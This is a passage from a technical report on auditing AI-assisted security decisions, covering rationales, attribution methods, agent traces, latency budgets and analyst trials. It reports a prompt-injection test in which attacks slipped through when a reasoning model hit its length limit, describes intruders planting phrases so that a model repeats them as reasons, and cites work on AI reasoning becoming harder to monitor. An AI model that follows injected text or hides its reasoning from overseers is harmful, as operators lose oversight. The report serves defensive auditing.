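2. In a separate call with a different prompt, the same model receives the message and its label. It must copy the supporting fields word for word, name the type of risk and propose one change that would reverse the label.

The researchers then tested the second pass by rerunning the first on altered messages. To alter a message, they kept only the copied fields, removed those fields, or made the proposed change.

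| Test | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Copied evidence appears word for word in the message | 100% |
| Label survives with only that evidence, and confidence doesn't fall | 95.64% |
| Label changes when the evidence is removed | 73.15% |
| The same, for critical messages | 95.27% |
| The same, for normal messages | 44.19% |
| Proposed change reverses the label | 23.43% |

The detector was about 98 per cent accurate on both public datasets in the study. The best conventional detector reached 97.6 per cent on one and 99.9 per cent on the other.

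An auditor can repeat the word-for-word check with a simple text search. The check rules out invented evidence, but a field can appear in the message without having affected the label. The removal test is more informative because it shows that the label changes without those fields. However, removing three fields discards half of such a short message, and the paper reports no comparison with removing random fields, so some labels might have changed whichever fields were missing.

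The figure for normal messages may be low because no particular field makes a message normal when nothing is wrong with it. The overall 73 per cent is a poor guide to live traffic because it depends on the proportion of critical messages. The rates for critical and normal messages imply that about 57 per cent of the tested messages were critical. If only 1 per cent were critical and both rates stayed the same, the overall rate would be about 45 per cent.

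The proposed changes failed to alter the decision more than three times out of four. An organisation that logged such a change as "what would have altered the decision" without testing it would usually be wrong. Testing it takes only one more run, and the result should be logged too.

None of these tests covers the one-sentence rationale from the first pass, though an operator may read it first. The tests also can't show that the label was correct. A model that wrongly treats a routine command as dangerous can still copy the command accurately and change its label when the command is removed. In 1.13 per cent of critical verdicts, the evidence included none of the fields that the system treats as high-risk. The system flags these verdicts for a silent retry, so its log should also keep the first attempt, which an auditor would particularly want to see.

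### What a confidence field measured

Another group of models writes no reasons. These decision models receive a description of a case and a question with fixed options, and return a probability for each option in a single step. Software can use the result immediately to block a request or approve an agent's action. Delaunay audited seven of them on five sets of 300 cases, running every model in the program Ollama.

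Along with the probabilities, Ollama returns a field named "confidence". It turned out to contain no separate estimate of uncertainty. In the version that Delaunay used for the main tests, the program calculates it from the highest probability and the number of options, K:

confidence = (highest probability − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

The confidence score is 0 when the probabilities are evenly split and 1 when one option has all the probability. With two options, a probability of 0.77 becomes a confidence of 0.54. An earlier version calculated confidence from how evenly the probabilities were spread across all the options. For probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the old formula gives 0.632 and the new one 0.844. If an organisation automatically closed alerts at a confidence of 0.80, an alert with these probabilities would go to an analyst before the update and close without review after it,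 even though the model and its probabilities were the same.

The confidence field can also mislead when software combines options. Suppose a model gives 0.40 to "harmless", 0.30 to "malware" and 0.30 to "phishing", and the software merges the last two into "attack". The probability of an attack is 0.60, but the confidence field still contains 0.10, which Ollama calculated from the original three options. Logging all the probabilities and the software version would let an auditor resolve the discrepancy.

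### When the wording of a request changes the answer

The way a request is written can affect a language model's verdict, whereas a conventional model receives the same features in a fixed format each time. Shuffling the order of the options changed 9.8 per cent of one small model's answers and 2.9 per cent of another's, but at most 1.3 per cent for the other models tested.

Asking two questions in one request had larger effects on some models. It changed 15.2 per cent of one model's multiple-choice answers and 13.7 per cent of another's yes-or-no answers, while four of the seven models changed fewer than 1 per cent of either kind. Adding an unrelated question, such as whether the text was in English, made little difference, so the content of the second question seems to matter more than the extra length. Delaunay had seen large shifts in one of the small models, but they disappeared after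 an update to Ollama. An auditor who wants to repeat a verdict therefore needs the whole request as sent, including the other questions and the order of the options.

Vague questions can also make calibration worse. Asked whether a patient required immediate care, one model answered yes for every patient in the two most urgent groups. The answer key counted only the most urgent group, so the model was 66.7 per cent accurate, with a calibration error of 0.269. When the question explicitly excluded the other groups, accuracy rose to 88.7 per cent and the error fell to 0.070. The question "Is this session suspicious?" is also too vague. "Should the software suspend this session, rather than ask for a second proof of identity or leave it alone?" is closer to the organisation's decision.

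Models that did well on one kind of input also didn't always do well on another. The smallest model was the most accurate on ordinary sentence pairs, at 96.0 per cent. On pairs built to trap models that rely on overlapping words, its accuracy fell to 73.7 per cent, with a calibration error of 0.178. The five models with at least three billion parameters had calibration errors between 0.025 and 0.087 on these pairs. All the test sets were balanced, with equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests in the security set, so these figures wouldn't carry over to a SOC where real attacks are rare.

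The security set contained 150 prompt injections, which are texts intended to make a model disregard its instructions, and 150 harmless requests. The largest decision model caught 96 per cent of the attacks without a false alarm, while one of the smallest caught only 11 per cent. When a general-purpose model, Qwen3.5-4B, wrote out its reasoning before answering, it reached its length limit without an answer on 63 requests, 59 of which were attacks. The test treated a missing answer as "harmless", so those 59 attacks got through. A log should record "no answer" as a separate outcome, because otherwise an auditor will see 63 "harmless" verdicts that the model never gave.

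### Whether attributions recover a known rule

Decision models can't explain their decisions, but they are fast enough for software to run them hundreds of times and calculate an attribution. To check attributions against a known answer, Delaunay planted rules in the questions. One rule was to classify a patient as needing immediate care if the note contained the word "saffron". The larger models followed such rules in about 85 to 96 per cent of cases. Delaunay then applied several attribution methods to a sample of the cases in which the models had followed the rules.

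When there was only one code word, every method nearly always found it. When either of two code words was enough, removing one word at a time worked badly because the other code word kept the probability high, and only 64 per cent of the top-ranked words were code words. The figure for LIME was 74 per cent, and it fell to 49 per cent when any of three words was enough. The figure for KernelSHAP stayed between 97 and 99 per cent.

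Even KernelSHAP's numbers don't reveal the rule, though. It gives two code words similar credit whether either is enough or the model needs both. An operator would want to know which, because ruling out one cause ends the alarm only if the model needed both. Running the model four times can settle it:

interaction = score with both − score with A only − score with B only + score with neither

In the earlier example of a new device and a high call rate, this is 0.80 − 0.05 − 0.03 + 0.01, or 0.73. A positive result means that the two features work together. If each feature alone had raised the score to 0.80, the result would be −0.79. The sign was right in at least 98 per cent of Delaunay's tests, but these started from the correct pair of words, which in practice somebody has to find first.

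### Traces of agents that take many steps

Some language models work as agents, which choose and use tools over many steps. To investigate the clerk's alert, an agent might read the sign-in log, query the equipment register and search for similar sessions before it reaches a verdict. A feature attribution explains one output in terms of one input, so an attribution for the verdict covers only the last step. If the agent misread the register at step 3 and reaches its verdict at step 9, the mistake is already part of the input for the verdict, and the attribution may correctly show that the model relied on it.

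A trace logs each step in order, including the tool calls, their inputs and their outputs. It is better evidence because most of its entries are logged facts, and an auditor can check the result returned by the register in the trace against the register itself.

In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared traces with attributions. They collected traces from 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web research tasks, and a language model checked each trace for six kinds of mistake without seeing whether the task had succeeded. In the airline tasks, agents lost track of the situation, for instance by relying on outdated information, in 53 per cent of failed runs and 19 per cent of successful ones. A reader can look in the trace for the step where this happened.

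For the comparison, they reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no features, one for each kind of mistake. They trained a simple model to predict success from these features and calculated SHAP values. The values ranked the mistakes by their overall influence on the predictions, but couldn't show where a particular run went wrong because the six features contain no steps or times. The experiment illustrates the difference between the two kinds of explanation more than it tests which is better.

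The 2.7 figure is also uncertain. The percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, but another table in the paper lists 22 failures and 28 successes. In the web tasks, only two runs succeeded, and losing track was no more common among the failures. A language model assigned the mistake labels, so an auditor should treat them as estimates and use the underlying trace as evidence.

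Traces can be too long to read. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti et al., 2026) mentions some that, together with the prompt, exceeded 250,000 tokens. The paper's system breaks the agent's task into requirements, such as establishing who owns a laptop. At each step it records whether the agent acted as if it had met the requirement, whether the agent's own text supports this, and whether any tool output supports it. Each "yes" needs a pointer to the exact place in the trace, and the software discards any claim without a valid one.

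If the agent lifts the suspension because it assumes the laptop belongs to the company, but no entry supports this, the system labels the step "ungrounded". If the only support is the agent's own earlier remark, the system labels the step "self grounded" and counts it as consistent behaviour. An auditor should be stricter here, because the agent may never have checked the register.

Vineis and colleagues compared the resulting reports with people's annotations of 32 traces from question-answering tasks. For one type of agent, the reports matched 90 per cent of the annotated items on average, against about 8 per cent when a language model filled in the same form directly. An item with any error counted as wrong. The match fell to 64 per cent on a set of traces that mainly contained the agent's reasoning and showed no explicit calls to outside tools.

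FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, publishes a control called *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability* that lists what to log about an agent's decisions. The table applies this control and the two trace studies to the clerk's case.

| Field | Entry for the clerk's case | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Alert on the suspended session, 02:17 | Why the agent started |
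| Versions | Model, instructions and tools | Whether a rerun uses the same system |
| Step and time | Step 3, 02:31 | The order of events |
| Tool and exact input | Equipment register, laptop's device identifier | Whether the agent looked up the right laptop |
| Output as returned | "Company-issued", with source and time | What the register contained, apart from the agent's summary |
| Agent's own text | "The laptop belongs to the company" | Whether the summary matches the output |
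| Working memory | Device status changed from "unknown" to "company-issued" | Whether later steps used the finding |
| Human input | None before the recommendation | Who approved what, and when |
| Outcome | Keep the session suspended until review | Whether the action followed the recommendation |

The audit record also needs entries for failed tool calls, because an agent that got an error from the register and carried on had less evidence than one that got an answer, even if both wrote the same conclusion.

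### Why keep the rationale

Rationales are still worth storing. An analyst can read one in seconds, and an auditor can search thousands of them. For example, the auditor could look up "scheduled backup" to find every alert that a model closed for that reason, then compare those alerts with the actual backup schedule. A rationale can also expose an error. If it describes the clerk's device as familiar while the log has "new device: yes", something went wrong, whether or not that sentence influenced the verdict. Chaduvula and colleagues call reasoning traces "necessary but insufficient" and recommend linking each stated intention to the action and tool output that followed.

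A rationale that agrees with the log proves much less, because the model may have mentioned the new device and relied on something else. If the rationale omits a forbidden input, such as the clerk's nationality, that doesn't show that the model ignored it. The organisation has to change that input and run the model again to find out. In Delaunay's emergency-room notes, 45 per cent of the words that Qwen3.5-4B gave as its reasons came from the planted medical signs, compared with 57 per cent of the words that SHAP ranked highest for the same model. These percentages measure how medically sensible the words were, but a sensible reason isn't necessarily the one the model used.

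Attackers can also influence the reasons a model gives. An intruder who can name a device might call it "approved security test", and the model might repeat this as a reason to close the alert. Keeping the tool's output separate from the model's text lets an investigator trace the phrase back to the intruder.

FINOS has recommended both more and less reliance on written reasoning. In its control, it asks organisations to have the agent write its reasoning before each tool call if the system has significant business impact, but warns that some providers hide part of the reasoning, which makes a complete record impossible. FINOS's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to an international consultation, recommends "decision and action traceability" in place of "chain-of-thought logging", because stated reasoning may not match what the model did.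 An organisation can follow both recommendations if it labels the reasoning as the model's own text and doesn't use it in place of a record of decisions and actions.

Written reasoning may also cover less of what models do in future. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. A Chinese news report on the institute's tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the example of GPT-6 Astra, which solved problems without written working. These problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for those earlier models could solve this way.

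## When to compute the explanation

Attributions and written rationales take time to produce, so an organisation has to decide what should wait for them. In the clerk's case, the software suspended the session at 02:17 and an analyst opened the alert at 02:20. An attribution that took two seconds would have been ready well before the analyst needed it. But if the software had waited for it before acting, the session would have stayed open two seconds longer.

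### The time budget

| Stage | Clerk's case | Can the explanation delay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Three minutes to collect 144 calls, a few milliseconds to score them | Only if both run on the same processors |
| Enforcement | Less than a second to suspend the session | Yes, if the software must explain before it acts |
| Explanation | About two seconds | |
| Human reading | Several minutes, from 02:20 | Yes, if the explanation isn't ready when the analyst opens the alert |

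At 48 calls a minute, a two-second wait would have let through one or two more calls, on top of the 144 already made. Network traffic allows much less time. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) sets a detection budget of 100 microseconds per flow (a series of packets between the same two endpoints), and its detectors took 8.6 to 37.3 microseconds on one processor core. An attribution that takes half a millisecond would take five times that budget.

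An organisation has five main options:

- use a model simple enough to explain itself
- explain before acting
- take a reversible action and explain it in parallel
- explain only when somebody asks
- train a second model to predict explanations quickly.

If a model is a weighted sum, each weight multiplied by its feature's value is already an explanation, and logging it adds almost no overhead. More complex detectors can also produce explanations as they run. *XION* (2026) presents a detector that learns how the features of network traffic normally depend on each other. The scores it computes for broken dependencies as part of detection also serve as evidence for the analyst, whereas SHAP needs an extra step after the alert. However, an organisation with an opaque detector would have to replace it to use this approach.

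Generating explanations on demand saves the most computing, because most decisions are never reviewed. It works only while the organisation can still load the model, baseline and reference input from the time of the decision. It also can't help an analyst who had to decide before anyone asked for the explanation.

### What one explanation costs

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for four attribution methods in their standard form and in "protocol-aware" variants, which are meant to avoid querying the model about impossible network traffic.

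| Method | Standard, mean ms | Protocol-aware, mean ms |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.01 | 6.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 54.6 |
| SHAP | 0.10 to 65 | 249 to 1,991 |
| LIME | 92 to 127 | 1,691 to 1,738 |

The ranges cover different models. For XGBoost, standard SHAP took 0.10 milliseconds and protocol-aware SHAP took almost two seconds, a 20,000-fold difference. El-Mahmoud and colleagues timed a prototype and don't report the hardware, so an organisation should measure its own system before relying on these figures.

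TreeSHAP's running time also depends heavily on the model. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, trained several detectors on the same traffic from connected devices. Explaining 5,000 cases took 701 seconds for a random forest and 1.5 seconds for XGBoost, or about 140 and 0.3 milliseconds per case. For ensembles with trees up to 100 levels deep, *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports 27 to 1,707 milliseconds per case.

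The reference inputs can affect computing time as much as the trees do. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) reports that the standard SHAP software needed 90 minutes to explain one large dataset against just 100 reference inputs, while the paper's algorithm took 162 seconds with the full reference set. The algorithm in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) was faster than standard TreeSHAP on all 12 XGBoost models tested, with a median speed-up of 3.84 times on ordinary processors. Organisations that rejected explanations as too slow a few years ago may want to time them again.

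### Explaining everything or only the alerts

If each worker computes one explanation at a time, the number of workers needed is the number of explanations per second multiplied by the seconds each one takes. At 2,000 decisions a second and 0.25 seconds per explanation, explaining every decision keeps 500 workers busy. If the software flags 0.1 per cent of decisions and explains only those, it computes two explanations a second, which keeps one worker busy half the time.

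An attacker can undo this saving by setting off alerts. If 20 per cent of decisions raise alerts during one minute, the software has 24,000 explanations to compute, and one worker finishes 240 in that time. After that minute, the worker completes four a second while two new requests arrive each second, so clearing the backlog takes about 3.3 hours. If the worker takes alerts in order, the explanation for a real intrusion detected just after the attack takes more than an hour and a half to arrive.

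*XAI-SDN* (2026) measures the throughput of a system that detects denial-of-service attacks. The system handles 60,606 flows a second without explanations. Computing explanations with TreeSHAP adds half a millisecond per flagged flow, and throughput fell to 1,953 flows a second in a test where 99 per cent of flows were attacks. The paper corrects an earlier claim that explanations added negligible overhead, which was based on the assumption that fewer than 5 per cent of flows were attacks. Even at 5 per cent, the same formula gives about 24,000 flows a second, 60 per cent fewer than without explanations.

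Computing explanations on separate processors prevents them from slowing detection. The organisation can also group near-identical alerts and explain one from each group. The log should identify the alerts that share an explanation and those that the software skipped because of overload.

A system that explains only its alerts produces no explanations for missed attacks, such as the intrusion that scored 0.55. Tolay tested rules for choosing which decisions to explain, aiming to include these missed attacks. On test data with equal numbers of attacks and harmless flows, covering about 90 per cent of missed attacks reduced computation by only 28 to 32 per cent. Covering 95 per cent reduced it by 15 to 23 per cent, and the reductions were much smaller when most of the traffic was attacks. For decisions not to act, it is usually better to store the inputs and explain on demand than to guess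 in advance which decisions an auditor will ask about.

### Reusing an earlier explanation

Software that scores a session every minute for eight hours could compute 480 explanations, most of them nearly identical. *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* (Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for temperature and power readings in data centres. Its software computes a new explanation when the score departs from its recent average, when the inputs have drifted, or when the last explanation is too old. Otherwise it shows the previous explanation, labelled as cached.

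On 48 hours of synthetic readings, the software computed fresh explanations for 8.1 per cent of temperature decisions and 4.6 per cent of power decisions. In a timing test, the average time per decision fell from 62.6 to 9.8 milliseconds. But a quarter of the anomalous events in one public dataset got no fresh explanation. Computing the same number of explanations at regular intervals or at random missed even more.

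A cached explanation doesn't explain the current score. The clerk's score fell to 0.58 at 02:31, when the equipment register showed that the laptop was company-issued. If the screen still displayed the attribution from 02:17, the analyst would see reasons for a score of 0.77 next to a score of 0.58. The screen and the record should both show the explanation's age.

### Training a network to predict explanations

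Some methods search for the best explanation of each case from scratch. A faster alternative is to train a network once and use it to predict explanations for new cases. *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (Nekka, Seba and colleagues, 2026) presents such a network for StrGNN, which detects unusual connections in networks that change over time. StrGNN uses the surroundings of a connection in five consecutive snapshots, so an explanation must identify both the nearby connections and the snapshot that mattered most.

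For test data, the researchers added artificial anomalies to UCI-Messages, a record of 59,835 interactions among 1,899 accounts. They compared several methods on the same detector, running each method three times.

| Method | Time per explanation | Stability | Overall fidelity | Timing of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random explanation | 0 ms | 0.002 | 0.201 | 0.973 |
| Gradient times input | 1.79 ms | 0.405 | 0.340 | 1.842 |
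| Separate search for each case | 178 ms | 0.538 | 0.383 | 0.836 |
| Trained network, simpler training goal | 0.63 ms | 0.863 | 0.209 | 1.081 |
| Trained network, full version | 0.66 ms | 0.913 | 0.286 | 1.601 |

Stability measures how similar the ranking of the evidence stays after a small change to the input, with 1 meaning identical. Overall fidelity combines how much the detector's confidence falls without the listed evidence and how well that evidence alone preserves the decision. The timing score divides the effect of removing the snapshot named in the explanation by the effect of removing a random one, so a score near 1 means the explanation's choice of snapshot was no better than chance.

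The separate search took about 270 times as long as the full trained network. Its overall fidelity was higher (0.383 against 0.286), but it was much less stable and did worse than random choice at identifying the snapshot that mattered.

High stability is weak evidence on its own, because an explainer can be consistently wrong. With the simpler training goal, the trained explainer reached a stability of 0.863, but its fidelity was barely above that of random explanations. When the researchers randomised the detector's weights, the trained explainer's explanations still had a correlation of 0.27 with the originals, because it had kept its own training.

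The results from Nekka and colleagues suggest that multiplying each input by its gradient is a viable way to explain a whole list of alarms quickly, although the researchers call the trained network the only viable option. The gradient method requires no training and would explain all 1,653 connections in the test set in about three seconds. Its fidelity and timing scores were higher than the trained network's, although its stability was less than half as high. The trained network's results also varied a lot between runs. The researchers treat differences of less than two standard deviations as ties, and by that rule the trained network's fidelity was no different from that of the gradient method or the separate search.

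The study covers one detector and one dataset with injected anomalies, so the ranking could differ for sign-ins. An organisation that trains an explainer also has to log its version and check that it still works whenever the detector changes.

### Acting first and explaining afterwards

Tolay's *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation* (2026) describes a gateway that protects connected devices, such as cameras and thermostats. It is a proposal, with no measurements yet. The gateway would work as follows:

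1. Software summarises each device's recent traffic and scores the risk.
2. A controller weighs the score, the confidence and the importance of the device, then selects a response from an approved list, such as a temporary block or a limit on traffic.
3. The controller writes the response and its expiry time into a table that the gateway consults for every packet.
4. Other software computes the explanation in parallel and attaches it to the log entry and the alert.
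5. The explanation helps to decide whether to confirm, narrow, extend or reverse the response.

The first malicious packets may still get through, because the gateway scores traffic after it has started to arrive. For critical devices such as hospital monitors, disruptive responses normally need higher confidence, a narrower scope or human approval. Tolay also wants future tests to measure explanation time separately from the time between decision and enforcement, because a combined measurement could make a fast block look slow when only the explanation was slow.

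The gateway would explain only selected events so that attackers could not overload the explainer. Some blocks might therefore have no explanation when an administrator first looks at them, and the administrator should be able to see whether one is pending.

Automatic expiry would let an intruder get back into the clerk's account just by waiting, as would restoring a session whenever its score falls. The software could instead replace the suspension with a milder restriction, such as requiring a second proof of identity.

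### What a late explanation must carry

Suppose the analyst upheld the suspension at 02:22, but a queue delayed the clerk's explanation until 02:26. If the record has only one timestamp, an auditor may assume that the analyst relied on an explanation that didn't exist yet. The record needs separate timestamps for the explanation, along with the state of the model when it made the decision.

| Item | Entry for the clerk's session |
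|---|---|
| Decision | 02:17:04 |
| Explanation completed | 02:26:31 |
| First displayed to the analyst | 02:27:10 |
| State explained | Model 4.2, baseline 212, feature values from 02:17:04 |
| Reference input and explainer version | Set 12, explainer 2.3 |
| Score reproduced | 0.77 |
| Status | Completed late |

Reproducing the score is a simple way to check that the explainer used the right model. If it had loaded version 4.3 by mistake, it would have explained a score of 0.66, and the mismatch would have revealed the error. If a model updates continuously, its version number may not identify its exact state, so the software should save a copy of the model or a recoverable checkpoint when it acts.

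When there is no explanation, the status matters because an empty field could mean "pending", "failed" or "skipped because of overload", and an auditor would interpret each differently.

### The price of waiting for a person

Human review usually takes far longer than computing an explanation. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a 200-person company with systems modelled on Google's published designs. A language model judged the alerts from a two-day run with 73 attacks, and the simulation compared different responses.

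When a person reviewed every alert, the company contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes, with 76 reviews a day. Under automatic containment, the software isolated the affected account or machine whenever the model classified an alert as malicious with a stated confidence of at least 0.8. It closed alerts classified as benign and sent the rest to a person. This contained 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes, with six reviews a day. Two of the 16 daily actions were wrongful, such as isolating an engineer who was dealing with an incident. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.95 reduced this to 1.3 of 14 daily actions.

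The 28.7 minutes is based on review times drawn from an assumed distribution, not measured from real analysts. An attribution that takes two seconds to compute would add only about 0.1 per cent to it.

Automatic containment was about 20 minutes faster but contained 15 fewer attacks, largely because the model wrongly closed alerts about real attacks. As a rough estimate, if every minute of an attack does the same harm and the median times are treated as averages, human review allowed about 918 minutes of attack (32 × 28.7). Automatic containment allowed about 151 minutes (17 × 8.9), plus the duration of the other 15 attacks. It allowed less harm than human review only if those 15 attacks would have lasted less than about 51 minutes on average.

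The simulation didn't include a policy that contains attacks automatically but leaves every closure to a person. Such a policy might keep much of the speed while missing fewer attacks.

The share of wrongful actions would probably be higher in practice, because the simulated company suffered about 49 attacks a day. If attacks were ten times rarer but wrongful actions stayed at two a day, correct actions would fall from 14 a day to 1.4, and most automatic actions would be wrong. A confidence threshold may not help much, because some models that Canale fine-tuned reported 0.9 on every answer, so any threshold would accept either all of their "malicious" verdicts or none. Canale recommends automatic action only for a narrow set of high-confidence cases in which a mistake would affect little else.

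### Choosing by reversibility and harm

Whether to act before an explanation and review are ready depends on what an attacker could do in the meantime and how much of a mistake the organisation could undo. If p is the probability of an attack, acting first does less expected harm when

p × harm during the wait > (1 − p) × lasting harm of a wrongful action × share of mistakes that waiting prevents

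The clerk's corrected probability is 0.03. If an intruder would do 10 units of harm before an analyst responded, the left side is 0.3. Suppose review would prevent 90 per cent of wrongful suspensions. If the analyst can restore the session within minutes, a wrongful suspension might do only 0.1 units of lasting harm, so the right side is about 0.09 and the software should act first. If the suspension would make the clerk miss a payment deadline and suffer 1 unit of harm, the right side is about 0.87 and the software should wait.

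Delaying a decision just to compute the attribution is rarely worthwhile, even if it takes only two seconds. The attribution can't prevent a mistake unless a person reads it or a rule uses it first. For example, a rule could block any suspension that depends mainly on a forbidden feature.

| Decision | Harm if it is wrong | When to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Allow a session | A missed attack | Store the inputs, then explain on demand and for a random sample |
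| Ask for a second proof of identity | A short delay | Act first and explain on demand |
| Suspend the clerk's session | An interruption, usually brief | Act first, explain in parallel and set a deadline for review |
| Disconnect a hospital monitor | Possible danger to a patient | Explain and get approval first, with only a narrow traffic limit in the meantime |
| Wipe a laptop | Permanent loss of data | Explain and get approval first, with the laptop disconnected in the meantime |

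## What operators do with explanations

An explanation that is ready when the analyst opens the alert helps if it makes the analyst more likely to accept correct verdicts and reject wrong ones. If the analyst accepts more verdicts of both kinds, the explanation has only increased agreement. Researchers can distinguish these two effects only if their study includes wrong verdicts. Chowdhury and Tanvir note that few studies have measured how different displays affect analysts' decisions.

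*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of mistake that come from relying too much on software. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem the software didn't flag. Wrongly upholding the clerk's suspension would be an error of commission, and overlooking the intruder who scored 0.55 would be an error of omission. According to earlier research summarized in the paper, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the software's answer is easy compared with working out the answer alone.

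### An early test of SHAP

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested whether SHAP values help people judge a classifier's alerts. Most of the 159 participants were students, and the alerts were unrelated to security.

In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether a model was right to predict that each of ten people earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered once with five features and the model's confidence score, then again with SHAP values added. Their accuracy was 59 per cent without SHAP values and 61 per cent with them, but the difference was not significant. A further test indicated that any real difference was smaller than five percentage points, so a lack of data doesn't explain the result.

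In the second experiment, 57 people judged predictions about pupils' mathematics grades, this time with 13 features. SHAP again made no significant difference to accuracy or mental effort, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

The explanations changed what people paid attention to. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 participants who saw SHAP values mentioned the number of absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't. But noticing an extra feature didn't make people measurably better at spotting wrong predictions.

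In written reflections on the first experiment, participants cited the model's confidence score more often than anything except the feature values. When a SHAP explanation seemed odd, they typically mentally adjusted the score up or down. Weerts and colleagues find this concerning because raw scores are often poorly calibrated. An analyst who adjusted the clerk's score of 0.77 this way would start from a number about 25 times too high.

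These results may not carry over to a SOC. People can look through five or 13 familiar features without help, but explanations might help more when an alert has hundreds of technical features.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, reports a much closer test, which Microsoft ran on its own product. The agent sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious. The trial recruited 167 professional analysts from outside the company, and each classified 25 emails as malicious or not, with higher pay for speed and accuracy. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

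- Control (52 analysts): the emails came in random order, with no mention of AI.
- Blind (59 analysts): the emails that the agent considered malicious came first, but the analysts didn't know why.
- Aware (56 analysts): the order was the same, and the analysts also saw the agent's verdict, a short rationale and a notice about its accuracy. According to the notice, about 80 per cent of its "malicious" verdicts and 95 per cent of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

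The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono created some. To plant a missed attack, Bono changed the verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and attached a plausible rationale for a harmless email of that type. Every analyst got one planted missed attack and one planted false alarm.

| Email | Analyst's answer | Aware | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that the agent called malicious | Malicious (right) | 88% | 82% |
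| Harmless email that the agent called harmless | Harmless (right) | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless email that the agent called malicious | Malicious (wrong) | 54% | 48% |
| Attack that the agent called harmless | Harmless (wrong) | 46% | 17% |

About 26 of the 56 aware analysts missed the planted attack, compared with about 9 of the 52 controls. The gap of 29 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

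The aware analysts didn't simply accept "malicious" verdicts. They spent 53 per cent more time on malicious emails than the controls did, and they weren't significantly more likely to accept the planted false alarm. That last comparison is weak because each analyst saw only one such email. The aware analysts' true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13 points lower than the controls' to 25 points higher.

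Trusting the "harmless" verdicts also had benefits. An aware analyst raised about four fewer false alarms than a control on the 19 harmless emails that the agent had classified correctly, but missed 0.29 more attacks per queue. The agent's help with these emails was therefore worthwhile unless a missed attack does more than about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm. The trial paid four times as much for a correct answer on an attack as for one on a harmless email, but a phishing email that leads to ransomware could easily do thousands of times as much harm as a wasted review.

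The trial can't show how much of the over-reliance came from the explanations, because the verdict, the rationale and the accuracy notice always appeared together. A bare verdict might have had the same effect. The order of the emails may also have contributed, since the aware analysts reached the planted miss only after the five emails the agent had flagged. The blind group saw the same order, but Bono's published comparison of these errors omits that group.

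Aware analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as controls. Bono attributes 83 per cent of the gain to the agent sorting the queue and 17 per cent to its verdicts and explanations. If 20 per cent of emails were malicious and the agent had 80 per cent precision and recall, analysts would find 3.1 times as many, and the gain would split the same way.

These gains are calculated as if analysts read only the 11 emails, out of 93, that the agent called malicious, so a large gain is almost guaranteed if the agent is accurate. In the trial itself, analysts read every email. The aware group took 11 per cent less time overall, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

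### What analysts want and what they use

*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24. It reports that analysts would accept less accurate outputs if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. That would be worrying, because a vendor could then make up for a weaker model with more persuasive explanations. But the study collected opinions and didn't measure decisions, and it published little evidence for this claim. One analyst remarked that extra information that was "60%" accurate could still save time about 60 per cent of the time. That may be true of a hint about where to look, but 60 per cent accuracy would be far too low for closing alerts.

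The interviews better support the finding that different roles want different levels of detail. Nine interviewees worked in triage, 11 in incident response and four in threat hunting or other senior roles. Triage analysts wanted a short summary, known warning signs such as a blacklisted domain, and a next step. Incident responders wanted a timeline connecting related alerts, and the senior analysts wanted to see the model's internals and its uncertainty. Interviewees rarely mentioned using detailed feature contributions during live triage.

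Rastogi and colleagues also propose that trust rises with detail, then falls when there is too much. The trust scores they published, which are only part of their data, show only the rise, averaging 4.8 out of 10 for low complexity, 6.5 for medium and 8.3 for high. But several interviewees described skipping long explanations when in a hurry, so too much detail may slow them down even if it doesn't reduce their trust.

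*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation in a small experiment. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students classified simulated alerts, with four alerts for each style.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Seconds per alert | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
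| What would change the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

The last style did best, but not significantly better than the third. Written reasons were the fastest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically.

Every participant received an explanation, so the experiment can't show that any of the styles is better than none. Each percentage is also based on only 96 decisions, and Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the recommendations preliminary. The study reports that "trust calibration" improved too, but it measured this with a questionnaire about how much people trusted the system. Microsoft similarly describes its phishing agent's explanations as a way to build trust in the output. In both cases, more trust is desirable only if the system deserves it.

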